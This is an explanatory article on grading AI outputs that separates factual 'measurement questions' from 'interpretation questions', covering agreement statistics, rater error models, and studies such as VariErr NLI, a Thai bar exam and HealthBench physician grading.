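# Measurement questions and interpretation questions in grading AI outputs

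## What are measurement questions and interpretation questions?

Grading AI outputs means deciding how good a language model's answers are. Developers grade answers to compare models, choose which version to release, and train new models towards higher scores. People do part of this grading, and language models do much of the rest because people cannot read answers as fast as models write them. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) mentions one company whose software drafts notes for more than a million medical encounters a week.

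Most answers raise several questions for a grader. Suppose a bakery owner gives a chatbot a supply contract and asks for a summary and advice on whether to sign. The answer states that either side can end the contract with 60 days' notice, mentions that the supplier may raise prices every quarter, and recommends signing.

Anyone can check whether 60 days is right by looking up the termination clause in the contract, so a grader who accepts "90 days" has made a mistake. But the contract doesn't determine whether the advice is proportionate to the risk, and two careful lawyers could read it correctly and still disagree. One might think that the price clause alone is reason to negotiate first. The other, who knows how hard it is for a small bakery to find a second supplier, might find the advice sensible.

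Whether the notice period is correct is a **measurement question**, meaning it has one right grade that checking the facts could settle. Whether the advice is proportionate is an **interpretation question**, because careful, informed people can defensibly grade it differently.

These definitions depend on what could justify a grade, not on how many graders agree. Some measurement questions are very hard. An expert may need days to check whether a long proof is valid, and other experts may get it wrong, but there is still a right grade. Graders can also be unanimous on an interpretation question, as they probably would be if the model had advised the owner to stake the whole bakery on a contract with no upside. Telling the two kinds apart in practice is therefore a separate problem.

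### The people, models and documents involved

A *rater* is a person who grades. An *AI grader* is a large language model (LLM) that grades another model's output; much of the literature calls it an "LLM judge". A *reward model* also scores outputs, and developers use its scores to train another model to score higher. Abou Mrad and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the model applies written criteria, as an AI grader does, or scores without them, as a reward model does.

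Graders can use two kinds of document. An *authoritative reference*, or answer key, is an answer or source that the grader takes as correct, such as the contract. A *rubric* is a written standard that lists what to look for in an answer and how much each item is worth. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade law exams, describes analytic rubrics, which break the expected answer into *criteria* with points or levels for each. For the bakery's answer, one criterion could be "States the 60-day notice period" and another "the advice is proportionate to the risk". A single rubric can contain both measurement and interpretation questions, so it makes little sense to classify a whole answer, or a whole test, as one or the other.

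Other writers use "objective" and "subjective" for roughly this distinction, but they don't all draw it in the same place. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) calls items objective if their target answers are factual, verifiable or part of widely shared cultural knowledge, and subjective if they have no single fixed answer. *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning in law and finance, required the experts who wrote its rubrics to make every criterion "objective", meaning that a majority of readers should agree on whether an answer meets it. This is a sensible requirement, but it defines objectivity by expected agreement, and a majority can agree on something false.

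### The two-track rule

Under the proposal being studied, the **two-track rule**, the grade for a measurement question comes from one authoritative reference, and the grade for an interpretation question comes from the *concurrence* of several raters. Concurrence means that the raters agree after grading the same item.

In the bakery case, if three raters all skim the wrong clause and vote for 90 days, the notice period is still 60 days, so a vote is the wrong way to settle it. For the advice, an answer key written by one lawyer would make one defensible opinion the standard and mark every other defensible opinion wrong.

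Abou Mrad and colleagues come close to this rule in their advice on AI graders for medical notes. Their example is a note that leaves out an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. The note either kept the instruction or it didn't, so they advise treating disagreement among clinicians as an error, resolving it by *adjudication* (discussion or a ruling, rather than a vote), and comparing the AI grader with the adjudicated label. But clinicians can differ for defensible reasons on whether a note is "complete enough", and for that question they want the AI grader's verdict to fall within the range of the clinicians' judgments.

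Requiring a grader to fall within the range of clinicians' judgments is less strict than requiring concurrence. A grader who agrees with a minority of clinicians can still be within the range. Anyone who relies on concurrence also has to decide what to do when six raters split three to three.

German examination law makes a similar distinction but handles interpretation questions differently. As Nagl explains, a court will fully review whether an examiner marked a defensible legal solution as wrong. It mostly leaves judgments of persuasiveness and structure to the examiner, who must apply the same standards to every exam paper. The law thus leaves interpretation questions to one accountable person, rather than to an answer key or agreement among graders.

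Not every answer key comes from a source as firm as a contract. Abou Mrad and colleagues contrast two medical examples. A surgical risk calculator's predictions could be checked against what had actually happened, because the outcomes of 1,414,006 patients were on record. For a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, the reference was the majority decision of at least seven ophthalmologists. Whether an eye is diseased is a question of fact, but the developers relied on agreement among experts because they had no better check. When the facts are unavailable, a measurement question can be graded by agreement, as an interpretation question would be.

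### An older division into three

Social scientists faced the same problem in content analysis, where researchers sort texts or broadcasts into categories. In 1999, Potter and Levine-Donnerstein divided the material into three classes according to how much the person sorting it must contribute. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) applies this scheme to the labels people give AI data.

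| Class | Example from Kraus and Kroll | Example from the contract answer |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest content: visible on the surface | How often the name "Susan" occurs in a document | Whether the figure "60 days" appears |
| Latent pattern content: guidelines can define it well, but some reasonable disagreement remains | What an ambiguous image shows | Whether the answer warns about the price increases |
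| Latent projective content: raters draw on their own background and beliefs | Whether a text is sexist or political | Whether the advice is proportionate to the risk |

Questions about manifest content are measurement questions, and questions about latent projective content are interpretation questions. Questions about latent patterns can be either, depending on the answer being graded. Suppose the criterion is whether an answer contains a warning about prices. If the model wrote "the supplier can raise your prices every quarter, so budget for it", the answer contains one. If it never mentioned prices, the answer doesn't. But if it wrote only that "prices are subject to clause 7", raters could defend either judgment. The criterion is therefore a measurement question for the first two answers and an interpretation question for the third.

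Kraus and Kroll imagine a similar case, in which raters must separate factual sentences about religion from evaluative ones. They expect high agreement that "Easter is a Christian holiday" is factual and that a sentence ranking religions by peacefulness is evaluative. They expect raters to split on "The pure misery in these men's eyes is heartbreaking. Bless them!" These are predictions, not results, but they are plausible, and they suggest classifying individual items, rather than whole tasks, as measurement or interpretation questions.

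### Disagreement as noise or as information

When two raters give the same answer different grades, a developer can treat the difference as noise around one true grade. The usual remedies are then to take the majority label, have the raters discuss the item until they agree, or discard it. Alternatively, the developer can keep the difference as information about the item and the raters.

The noise view is attractive partly because it is convenient. One grade per item makes an answer key, which anybody can use to compute how often a model is right. The view is also often true. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) describes random disagreement from passing inattention or fatigue, and there is no reason to preserve that. Plank (2022) strongly criticizes the single answer key in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, but accepts that it makes sense for questions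 on which people largely agree, such as whether an image contains a bird.

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued for the other view using sentences from medical texts. Raters named the relation between two marked terms in each sentence. In one sentence, patients with kidney failure who received gadolinium agents showed signs of fibrosis. Some raters chose "cause" and others chose "side effect", and most experts could not tell which it was from the sentence either.

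In a second pair of examples, all raters agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus expressed the relation "treats". They disagreed about a sentence saying that antibiotics were scarce and the authorities used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. The task and the disease were the same in both examples. The disagreement indicated that the second sentence was vaguer, which a majority vote would have hidden.

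Plank calls such plausible differences *human label variation* and distinguishes them from errors. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. The argument continues. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on data labelling from 2020 to 2025 and still criticised the habit of treating human disagreement as technical noise.

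Neither view holds for every question. Aroyo and Welty claim that, outside mathematics, truth is "entirely relative" and closely tied to consensus, but the notice period in a contract is a counterexample. A developer who assumes every question has one true grade will record a defensible opinion about the bakery's risk as a mistake. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) takes the more useful position that observed variation contains both signal and noise, often in the same data. For example, some of the disagreement on an interpretation question may come from a tired lawyer misjudging it.

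Disagreement can persist because a rater is consistently too harsh, so persistence alone doesn't make it signal. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* counts both ambiguous guidelines and a rater's stable biases as sources of systematic disagreement. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), stable tendencies of individual raters explained much of the disagreement in one language dataset, but that doesn't establish whether those tendencies were defensible.

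Comparisons between people and models have a similar limit. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that models agree with people much less on texts that also divide people, and attributes much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the text or the instructions. This is reasonable evidence that the item often causes the disagreement, but it doesn't show that the item has several right answers, since both people and models would also make mistakes on a difficult item with one right answer.

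### Agreement and accuracy

*Agreement* is how often graders give the same grade, and *accuracy* is how often the grade is right. People readily mistake agreement for accuracy, partly because agreement is much easier to measure.

Raw agreement is misleading even as a measure of agreement. If two raters pass nearly everything, they will match most of the time without reading a word. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. With Pₒ for the observed share of matches and Pₑ for the share that chance would produce, the formula is:

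κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Suppose two raters each pass 80 of 100 items and agree on 84. If they graded independently at those rates, they would both pass an item with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5, which means their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance agreement, and negative values are worse than chance.

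Kappa depends heavily on the pass rate. With the same 84 matches, kappa would be 0.68 if each rater passed 50 items and only 0.11 if each passed 90. Kraus and Kroll compared two filters meant to keep controversial questions away from a company chatbot. The filters gave the same label to 87% of 7,795 questions, but kappa was only 0.09 because both filters let most questions through. Three AI graders in *Demo* (2025) had an average kappa of 0.118, despite a high percentage of matches in a category where one label dominated.

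For scores on a scale, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from a chosen source, usually differences between the answers graded. The rest comes from sources such as differences in how strict graders are, or a grader's particular reaction to one answer. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The ICC was 0.58 for a single professor and 0.96 for the average of all 17.

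Both figures describe the same professors. If 0.58 of the variance in grades comes from the essays and 0.42 from everything else, averaging 17 independent grades cuts the 0.42 to about 0.025. The reliability of the average is then 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.025), or 0.96. A panel's average can therefore be very reliable even when its members disagree a great deal.

None of these statistics measures accuracy. Agreement sets an upper limit on two raters' average accuracy but guarantees very little. In the example of two raters who agree on 84 of 100 items, if every item is a measurement question with a pass or fail grade, exactly one rater is right on each of the 16 items where they differ. Their average accuracy could then be anywhere from 8%, if both are wrong on the other 84, to 92%, if both are right on them.

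The reason to worry about the lower end is that graders can share errors. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook, warn that two AI graders may agree because they have the same bias, such as a preference for longer answers. Averaging their scores reduces random error but not the shared bias. Truong and Koyejo compare such agreement to a bathroom scale that reads 70 kg no matter who steps on it, so its readings are perfectly consistent but useless.

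Interpretation questions have no single right grade, but agreement among raters can still mislead. Kraus and Kroll retell a story from Potter and Levine-Donnerstein about UCLA researchers who sorted television shows by violence and worked hard to make their raters agree. The raters did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would have chosen.

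## How can one tell which kind a given item is?

Anyone who applies the two-track rule must first sort the questions. This is easy for the bakery's contract. It is harder for a developer with thousands of criteria written by other people, who often has little information except a table of raters' grades. A statistical model of how raters arrive at grades helps determine how much the developer can learn from such a table.

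### Where a grade comes from

In survey research and psychological testing, researchers commonly treat a recorded answer as a true value plus an error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* applies this idea to the labels and grades that people give AI data. In its simplest form the model is:

Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + εᵢⱼₜ

Here Yᵢⱼₜ is the grade that rater i gives item j on occasion t, μⱼ is the item's true grade, and εᵢⱼₜ is the error. The truth μⱼ has no subscript for the rater, because this version assumes that all raters are aiming at the same truth. The error has three parts:

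εᵢⱼₜ = βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

The difficulty of the item, βⱼ, shifts all raters' scores in the same direction. The rater's own tendency, ρᵢ, such as harshness or a lack of expertise, carries over from item to item. Momentary noise, σᵢⱼₜ, comes from tiredness or distraction and changes from one occasion to the next. Suppose a mathematical proof deserves 8 points out of 10. It has a gap that most people overlook, which adds 1 point. The rater is harsh and takes off 2. Today he is also tired and misses a good step, which lowers the score by another 1. He records 8 + 1 − 2 − 1 = 6.

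When raters choose between categories, such as pass and fail, the sum μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ represents the rater's propensity to give the correct label. An S-shaped function, Φ, converts this sum into a probability.

A second version of the model gives each rater a truth of their own:

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

Now μᵢⱼ is the grade that rater i believes item j deserves, μⱼ is the part of that belief that raters share, and δᵢⱼ is rater i's stable departure from it. If the shared part for the bakery's advice is 6 points, a bold lawyer with δ = +2 aims at 8 and a cautious one with δ = −2 aims at 4, and they would do the same next month. Both can still slip, so the full model keeps the other terms:

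Yᵢⱼₜ ~ f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ)

The sign ~ means the grade is a random draw from a distribution f whose shape depends on the terms in brackets. The shared-truth version is right for a measurement question, but δᵢⱼ is necessary for an interpretation question.

Because μⱼ and βⱼ both depend only on the item, the grades reveal only their sum. No calculation on the grades can therefore detect a mistake that every rater makes. And if each rater grades each item only once, nobody can distinguish a stable reading, δᵢⱼ, from a momentary slip, σᵢⱼₜ.

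Grading the same items twice helps with the second problem. For *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six raters judged some of their images again after five months. Their new scores correlated with their old ones at 0.788, while different raters' scores correlated with each other at only 0.673. If momentary noise had caused all the disagreement, raters would have matched themselves no better than they matched each other. Some of the disagreement therefore came from stable differences between raters, though these could have been habits or misconceptions as easily as defensible readings.

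### Which source of variation dominates?

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* also offers a diagnostic for deciding which version of the model fits a set of data. It requires raters to review one another's labels and say whether each one is valid. The researchers then fit this equation:

logit P(Vₖᵢⱼ = 1) = α + lᵢ + rₖ + tⱼ + pᵢₖ

Vₖᵢⱼ is 1 if reviewer k approves the label that labeller i gave item j, and 0 otherwise. P is the probability of approval, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The constant α sets the general level of approval. The other terms describe how readily reviewers approve labeller i's work (lᵢ), how lenient reviewer k is (rₖ), how readily reviewers approve labels on item j (tⱼ), and how much more or less readily reviewer k approves labeller i's work than their separate records would predict (pᵢₖ).

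Comparing how much each term varies helps tell the two kinds apart. If raters approximate one truth, tⱼ should vary far more than the other terms, because some items confuse everybody and the raters are otherwise much alike. If raters hold stable, differing readings, lᵢ and pᵢₖ should vary far more than tⱼ, because approval depends on who gave the label and who reviews it.

In a hypothetical example, four lawyers review one another's labels on 100 answers, half easy to label and half hard. In the first case, all four are trying to find the same correct labels. In the second, two are cautious about risk and two are bold, and each lawyer reviews their own labels as they would those of the colleague who shares their attitude to risk.

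| | One shared truth | Stable, differing readings |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of a like-minded lawyer's label, easy answer | 95% | 95% |
| Approval of the other camp's label, easy answer | 95% | 40% |
| Approval of a like-minded lawyer's label, hard answer | 60% | 95% |
| Approval of the other camp's label, hard answer | 60% | 40% |
| Variance between items (tⱼ) | 1.6 | 0 |
| Variance between pairs (pᵢₖ) | 0 | 2.8 |

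When the lawyers' readings differ, each lawyer approves 67.5% of labels overall, and each answer's labels are approved 67.5% of the time. The averages would show no difference between lawyers or between answers, and the two camps would be visible only in the pairs.

### What four annotators can show

The researchers tried the diagnostic on data that Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues collected for *VariErr NLI* (2024) to separate errors from legitimate variation. The task was language inference, which means deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later (*From Ground Truth to Measurement* gives two months), they reviewed all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without names attached, and marked whether each made sense for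 its label.

According to the first sentence in one pair, newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents. According to the second, they could cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neither" because the first sentence gives no upper limit. One chose "follows" and another chose "contradicts", but on review both rejected their own explanations. That left "neither" as the only answer its supporters still stood behind, although the three-way split had looked like a matter of interpretation.

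This wasn't typical. Annotators reaffirmed 88.57% of their explanations, and of the 878 different labels on the 500 items, only 129 lost the support of everyone who had given them. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for any number of raters. So the data contained plenty of both error and lasting variation. But Weber-Genzel and colleagues took the items from sentence pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed, so the proportions are weak evidence about ordinary data.

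When the researchers fitted the diagnostic to 7,710 of the reviews, the variance was 1.16 for reviewers, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairs and 0.02 for labellers. They concluded that the individual-truth version described the data better, but these numbers don't support that conclusion very well. By their own profile, the labeller and pair variances should be much larger than the item variance, but together they are only about a quarter of it. The largest component is reviewers' leniency, and a reviewer who accepts weak explanations doesn't necessarily read the sentences differently. The pairs also include the four in which people reviewed their own work, so people favouring their own explanations could account for some of the pair variance.

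A second analysis counted a label as an error only if the labeller who gave it later rejected the explanation. The labeller variance was then 1.41 and the item variance almost zero. The researchers took this as a sign of stable individual readings, but it may only mean that some people admit mistakes more readily than others.

Four annotators are too few to estimate how much people differ. Even if each annotator's leniency were known exactly, a 95% confidence interval for the variance among reviewers in general would run from under 0.5 to over 15, a range that easily includes the item variance of 0.94. The annotators were also similar to one another, since all were either master's students in computational linguistics or the paper's first author. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* acknowledges that two annotators may agree because they share a shortcut or the same training, and that disagreement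 may reflect a difference between experts and novices. It therefore treats the diagnostic as evidence for legitimate variation, not as proof.

A more basic difficulty for the two-track rule is that the pair term pᵢₖ has no subscript for the item, so it averages over all 500 items. The diagnostic can suggest that a whole dataset leans towards one kind of question, but a developer deciding how to grade the next item needs a diagnostic that works on individual items.

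### Sort criteria, not answers

A study of the Thai bar examination shows how finely items have to be sorted. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026), three examiners and 26 AI graders graded the same 15 essay answers. All of them had the question, the official grading regulation, the answer key and the candidate's essay. Under the regulation, the score depends on whether the final answer matches the key and how good the reasoning is. A correct answer with "unusable" reasoning earns 0 to 1 points out of 10, and one with "good" reasoning earns 7 or 8.

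In answer C1, the candidate reached the correct conclusion on both parts of a company-law question. The answer key marks Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code as decisive for the first part. This section protects outsiders who dealt with a company in good faith. The candidate reasoned about good faith but never named the section. All three examiners agreed that the final answer was correct, but they gave it 1, 7 and 8 points.

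The examiner who gave 1 point treated the missing citation as fatal to the reasoning. The other two thought the substance was there. The regulation doesn't settle which reading is right, so both are defensible.

The first examiner's low grades on the answers that omitted the citation probably reflect a different reading of the regulation rather than general harshness (ρᵢ in the model). On the 12 answers without this problem, the first examiner scored about 0.7 points below the average of the other two. On the three that omitted the citation, the gap was 5.6 points. General harshness would have produced a similar gap on all the answers, not a much larger one on a point the regulation doesn't address. Three answers are a small sample, but the pattern is what δᵢⱼ would produce.

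It would be a mistake to call C1 an interpretation question and send the whole answer to a panel. It contains at least three criteria:

| Criterion | Kind | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer matches the key | Measurement | All three examiners agreed that it did |
| The essay names Section 1023/1 | Measurement | Anyone can check, and it didn't |
| The reasoning is good despite the omission | Interpretation | One examiner said no and two said yes |

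Only the last of these needs several raters. If a panel voted on a single overall score, that score would hide both the two settled criteria and the reason for the split. One also can't sort items by examination or subject, because agreement varied by question. Across all 15 answers the examiners' alpha was 0.36, which would normally suggest poor grading, but it was 0.75 on the ten answers to the other two questions and −0.34 on the five answers to this one.

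### Sorting by topic or wording

Splitting answers into criteria gives a developer many more items to sort. Sorting them by subject, with factual subjects treated as measurement and advice, ethics or style as interpretation, is quicker but can mislead. In *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation*, Kellert, Kondury and colleagues (2026) studied four raters' scores for people's answers to factual questions about COVID-19, such as how masks prevent illness. The raters scored the answers against official health guidance, yet weighted kappa, a version of kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement, ranged from 0.42 to 0.70 across seven questions.

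The scoring scheme is a likely explanation. Raters could give 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 depending on how much of the official answer a response contained. Whether a response mentions droplets is a measurement question, but how much credit to give a response that vaguely states half of the official answer is much less clearly one.

Kellert and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the questions, because the question explained 33.7% of the variance in scores and the identity of the rater only 1.1%. But this is variance in the scores, not in how much raters disagreed. If few respondents know how masks work, that question will have low scores even when all raters agree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) measured both and found that the criterion explained 15.8% of the variation in physicians' pass or fail grades, but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether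 they disagreed.

An item's wording is also an unreliable guide. *Autorubric* (2026) used a keyword search to group 931 rubric criteria by what they asked for. As one would expect, the disagreement rate was higher for criteria that called for critical analysis (27.9%) than for those that asked for an enumeration (14.8%). But criteria with a quantitative threshold had the highest rate, 36.7%, and criteria about depth had the lowest, 14.3%. The quantitative figure rests on only 30 judgments and may well be a fluke. Still, a criterion that seems to ask only for a count can require interpretation. If the criterion is "Names at least three risks" and an answer mentions rising prices and rising costs, the grader has to decide whether those are two risks or one.

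### Sorting by disagreement

Gruber and colleagues point out that calling a criterion an interpretation question because several people grade it differently easily becomes circular. People infer from disagreement that a task is subjective, then cite its subjectivity to explain the disagreement. Gruber and colleagues also list tasks usually considered objective in which labels vary, including identifying a word's part of speech.

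Raters can disagree about a hard factual question as much as about a matter of taste. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* gives the example of a true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. A rater with medical knowledge labels the claim true every time, and a rater without that knowledge labels it false every time. Their disagreement is stable, but whether the claim is true is still a measurement question.

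Annotations can differ even when the annotators' opinions don't. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) examined the emotions that three research assistants had assigned to 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Two of them named an emotion in 1,593 and 1,369 passages respectively, and the third in only 184. A passage that the third left blank can look like a disagreement, though a blank expresses no view. In other passages, two assistants may have chosen different emotions because the text conveys both. A single agreement score doesn't distinguish between these cases.

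More elaborate statistics can remove some of the noise. The model in *NUTMEG* (2025) estimates each rater's competence and looks for groups of raters who consistently differ, so it can discount careless raters without erasing a minority view. This improves on counting votes, but doctors and laypeople would also form two consistent groups on the vitamin D claim.

Agreement is an equally unreliable sign that a question has one right grade. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), new raters gave varying labels even on 12 language-inference items where the original raters had been unanimous. Raters also gave the same label for different reasons in about 13% of the data.

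Agreement among AI graders is an even riskier guide, because they can all take the same side on a question that divides people. On the five Thai answers where the examiners' alpha was −0.34, the three AI graders that the researchers studied most closely had an alpha of 0.68. Their scores for C1 were 5.5, 6 and 5.5. Of all 26 AI graders, 22 scored the contested answers in or near the two lenient examiners' range, and none consistently graded like the strict examiner. A developer who sorted items by AI agreement would have classified C1 as a measurement question and missed the examiners' dispute.

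*CalibratedRubric* (2026) describes one such method, which rates how "measurable" each criterion is by how often at least three AI graders agree on it. The rating correlated with agreement at 0.589 and 0.558 on two sets of criteria, but at only 0.127 on JudgmentBench, which includes human grades for comparison. Dropping the low-rated criteria from JudgmentBench still raised agreement with the human grades from 0.604 to 0.743. The method can therefore find criteria that are safer to automate, but a criterion that is safe to automate on average can still have a minority reading that goes unnoticed.

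### Asking someone to sort

A developer could also skip the grades and ask people directly how subjective each item is. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) had raters do this for whole texts, on a numerical scale. On 250 texts that were later rescored, no two raters' initial scores had a correlation stronger than about 0.24, positive or negative. When two of the raters scored these texts again, their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, which was higher than either rater's correlation with their own first scores. The first-round differences evidently did not reflect stable readings of the texts. Judging subjectivity takes skill, and people may need a trial round before their answers are useful.

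Models may do better than untrained people, but the evidence is mixed. When researchers had three AI models sort the criteria of HealthBench, a medical test, the models agreed only moderately. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used GPT-4's ratings of the explanations in their data to rank the labels by how likely each was to be an error. Annotators had withdrawn 46 of the 100 most suspect labels in this ranking, almost as many as the 47 found through the other annotators' reviews. Over the whole ranking, GPT-4 did clearly worse, with an average precision of 31.3% against 46.5%. GPT-4 is now an old model, so this result is better evidence of the task's difficulty than of what current models can do. Measuring how many independent dimensions the human scores need, as *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* does, may also help, but only where human scores already exist.

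It seems more promising to ask the raters why they differ. The annotators for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, reviewed and classified each of their apparent disagreements. They had initially given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on what they were labelling. After they corrected errors and set aside answers that were different but compatible, agreement was at least 72% for everything they labelled. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, meaning that annotators still preferred their own answer but accepted that the other rested on a valid understanding of the comment and the instructions. This is close to the definition of an interpretation question, but a table of grades doesn't show whether raters accept each other's answers as valid.

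Asking for reasons also has a weakness, because a rater who is confidently wrong will defend the wrong answer. The remedy is to have raters check their reasons against the source. In the bakery case, rereading the contract would correct a misreading of the notice period, but it might not settle a disagreement about the advice.

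## How much do experts disagree, and does the kind of question explain it?

Studies of school marking gave an early reason to doubt that experts nearly always agree on measurement questions and disagree mainly on interpretation questions. The two-track rule would be easiest to apply if they did.

### Teachers marking the same paper

In 1912, Starch and Elliott published a study in which English teachers gave widely varying marks to the same examination papers. In 1913 they repeated it with mathematics teachers and a geometry paper. *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005) reports that they expected more consistent marks in mathematics but found even more variation. A third study, of a history exam, found the widest spread of the three. According to *What We Know About Grading*, Starch and Elliott concluded that the variation came from "the examiner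 and method of examination" and not from the subject.

The geometry result is surprising because anyone who knows the subject can check whether a step in a proof is valid. But a mark also depends on how many points the teacher takes off for each fault. Starch and Elliott suggested that some teachers took points off for a paper's poor appearance while others ignored it, and that teachers from schools with different levels of achievement may have held different standards. So besides the measurement question of whether each step was valid, each teacher had to settle alone the interpretation question of how much to deduct for an untidy page.

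The teachers also disagreed about as much on a single answer as on the whole exam, measured as a percentage of the available marks. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have partly cancelled out in the total. With ten equally weighted answers, the spread of the total would have been only about a third of the spread for one answer. Since the spread didn't shrink, individual teachers' marking seems to have been harsh or lenient throughout the exam.

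A shared standard seems to remove much of this variation. A 1922 letter to the editor of Dartmouth Alumni Magazine described a mathematics paper that teachers without an agreed standard had marked anywhere from 28 to 92. It also described an examination board whose readers had common instructions and worked together for several days under supervision. Two readers' marks for the board's papers correlated at 0.986 in algebra and 0.956 in geometry. But correlations don't reflect constant differences in severity, so the marks would still correlate perfectly if one reader took ten more points off every paper than the other.

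In modern exams, where markers do share a standard, mathematics is marked more reliably, as Starch and Elliott expected. Newton, in *The reliability of marking of general certificate of secondary education scripts*, found that marking in the 1994 GCSE exams, which English pupils take at about 16, was extremely reliable in mathematics and notably less so in English. *Marking consistency metrics*, a report from the English exam regulator Ofqual, gives the probability that a candidate receives the "definitive" grade, the grade based on the mark the exam board takes as correct. This probability ranges from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. Ofqual accepts that some answers may have more than one legitimate mark, so some candidates who missed the definitive English grade may still have received a defensible one.

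Mathematics exams also tend to differ in format. *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement* reports that examiners generally agree more on structured questions than on essays, and agree more when the mark scheme is less subjective. The gap between 0.96 and 0.52 therefore combines the effects of subject, format and mark scheme.

### How physicians graded HealthBench

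Medical answers make a better test, because a single rubric can cover both whether an answer names the right treatment and whether its tone suits the patient. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a message for a model to answer. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

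Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe HealthBench's scoring in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful or mistaken content. The grader decides which criteria the answer meets, adds up their points, and divides the total by the sum of the positive points available. A negative result counts as 0.

One of their examples concerns a patient with hemophilia whose blood pressure keeps falling after a joint bleed:

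| Criterion | Points | Did the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences | +10 | No |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | Yes |
| Recommends factor replacement and gives a specific dose | +8 | No |

The answer earns −10 + 7 = −3 points out of a possible 25, so its score is 0. If a grader had found a call for help in the opening sentences, the first two verdicts would change and the score would be 17/25, or 0.68. So a disagreement about one sentence can move an answer from the bottom of the scale to well above the middle. These four criteria are close to measurement questions. HealthBench also has criteria that depend much more on the grader's judgment, such as whether an answer hedges appropriately.

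To find out how well an AI grader matched physicians, OpenAI had 186 physicians grade answers using 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. The physicians made 60,896 judgments on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer paired with one criterion. They judged that the answer met the criterion 77% of the time.

Raw agreement is misleading when most verdicts are passes, so OpenAI reported a statistic called macro-F1. For the verdict "met", the F1 score is:

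F1 = 2B / (2B + D)

Here B is the number of cases that both graders marked "met", and D is the number that only one marked "met". A second F1 score is calculated the same way for "not met", and macro-F1 is the average of the two. A grader who marked every case "met" would match 77% of the physicians' labels but have F1 scores of 0.87 and 0, for a macro-F1 of 0.435.

GPT-4.1, which OpenAI used as its grader, had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. Physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. The grader therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but the physicians' own agreement was modest. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Two physicians who each passed 77% of cases at random would disagree on 35.4%, so the physicians' actual kappa was only about 0.36.

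### Where the physicians' disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the sources of these splits in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. They first divided up the variance in the physicians' "met" and "not met" verdicts. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of it and the criterion explained 15.8%, which leaves 81.8% unexplained.

The 2.4% indicates that few of these physicians were generally harsh or lenient, unlike Starch and Elliott's teachers. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the rate of splits fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

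Borgohain and Mariathas treat the unexplained 81.8% as noise: individual physicians' reactions to particular cases and their momentary inconsistency. But their model has no term for the case, so the 81.8% also includes real differences between answers. If one answer clearly recommends emergency care and another clearly doesn't, two physicians can agree completely on both, and the difference between the answers is still part of the unexplained 81.8%.

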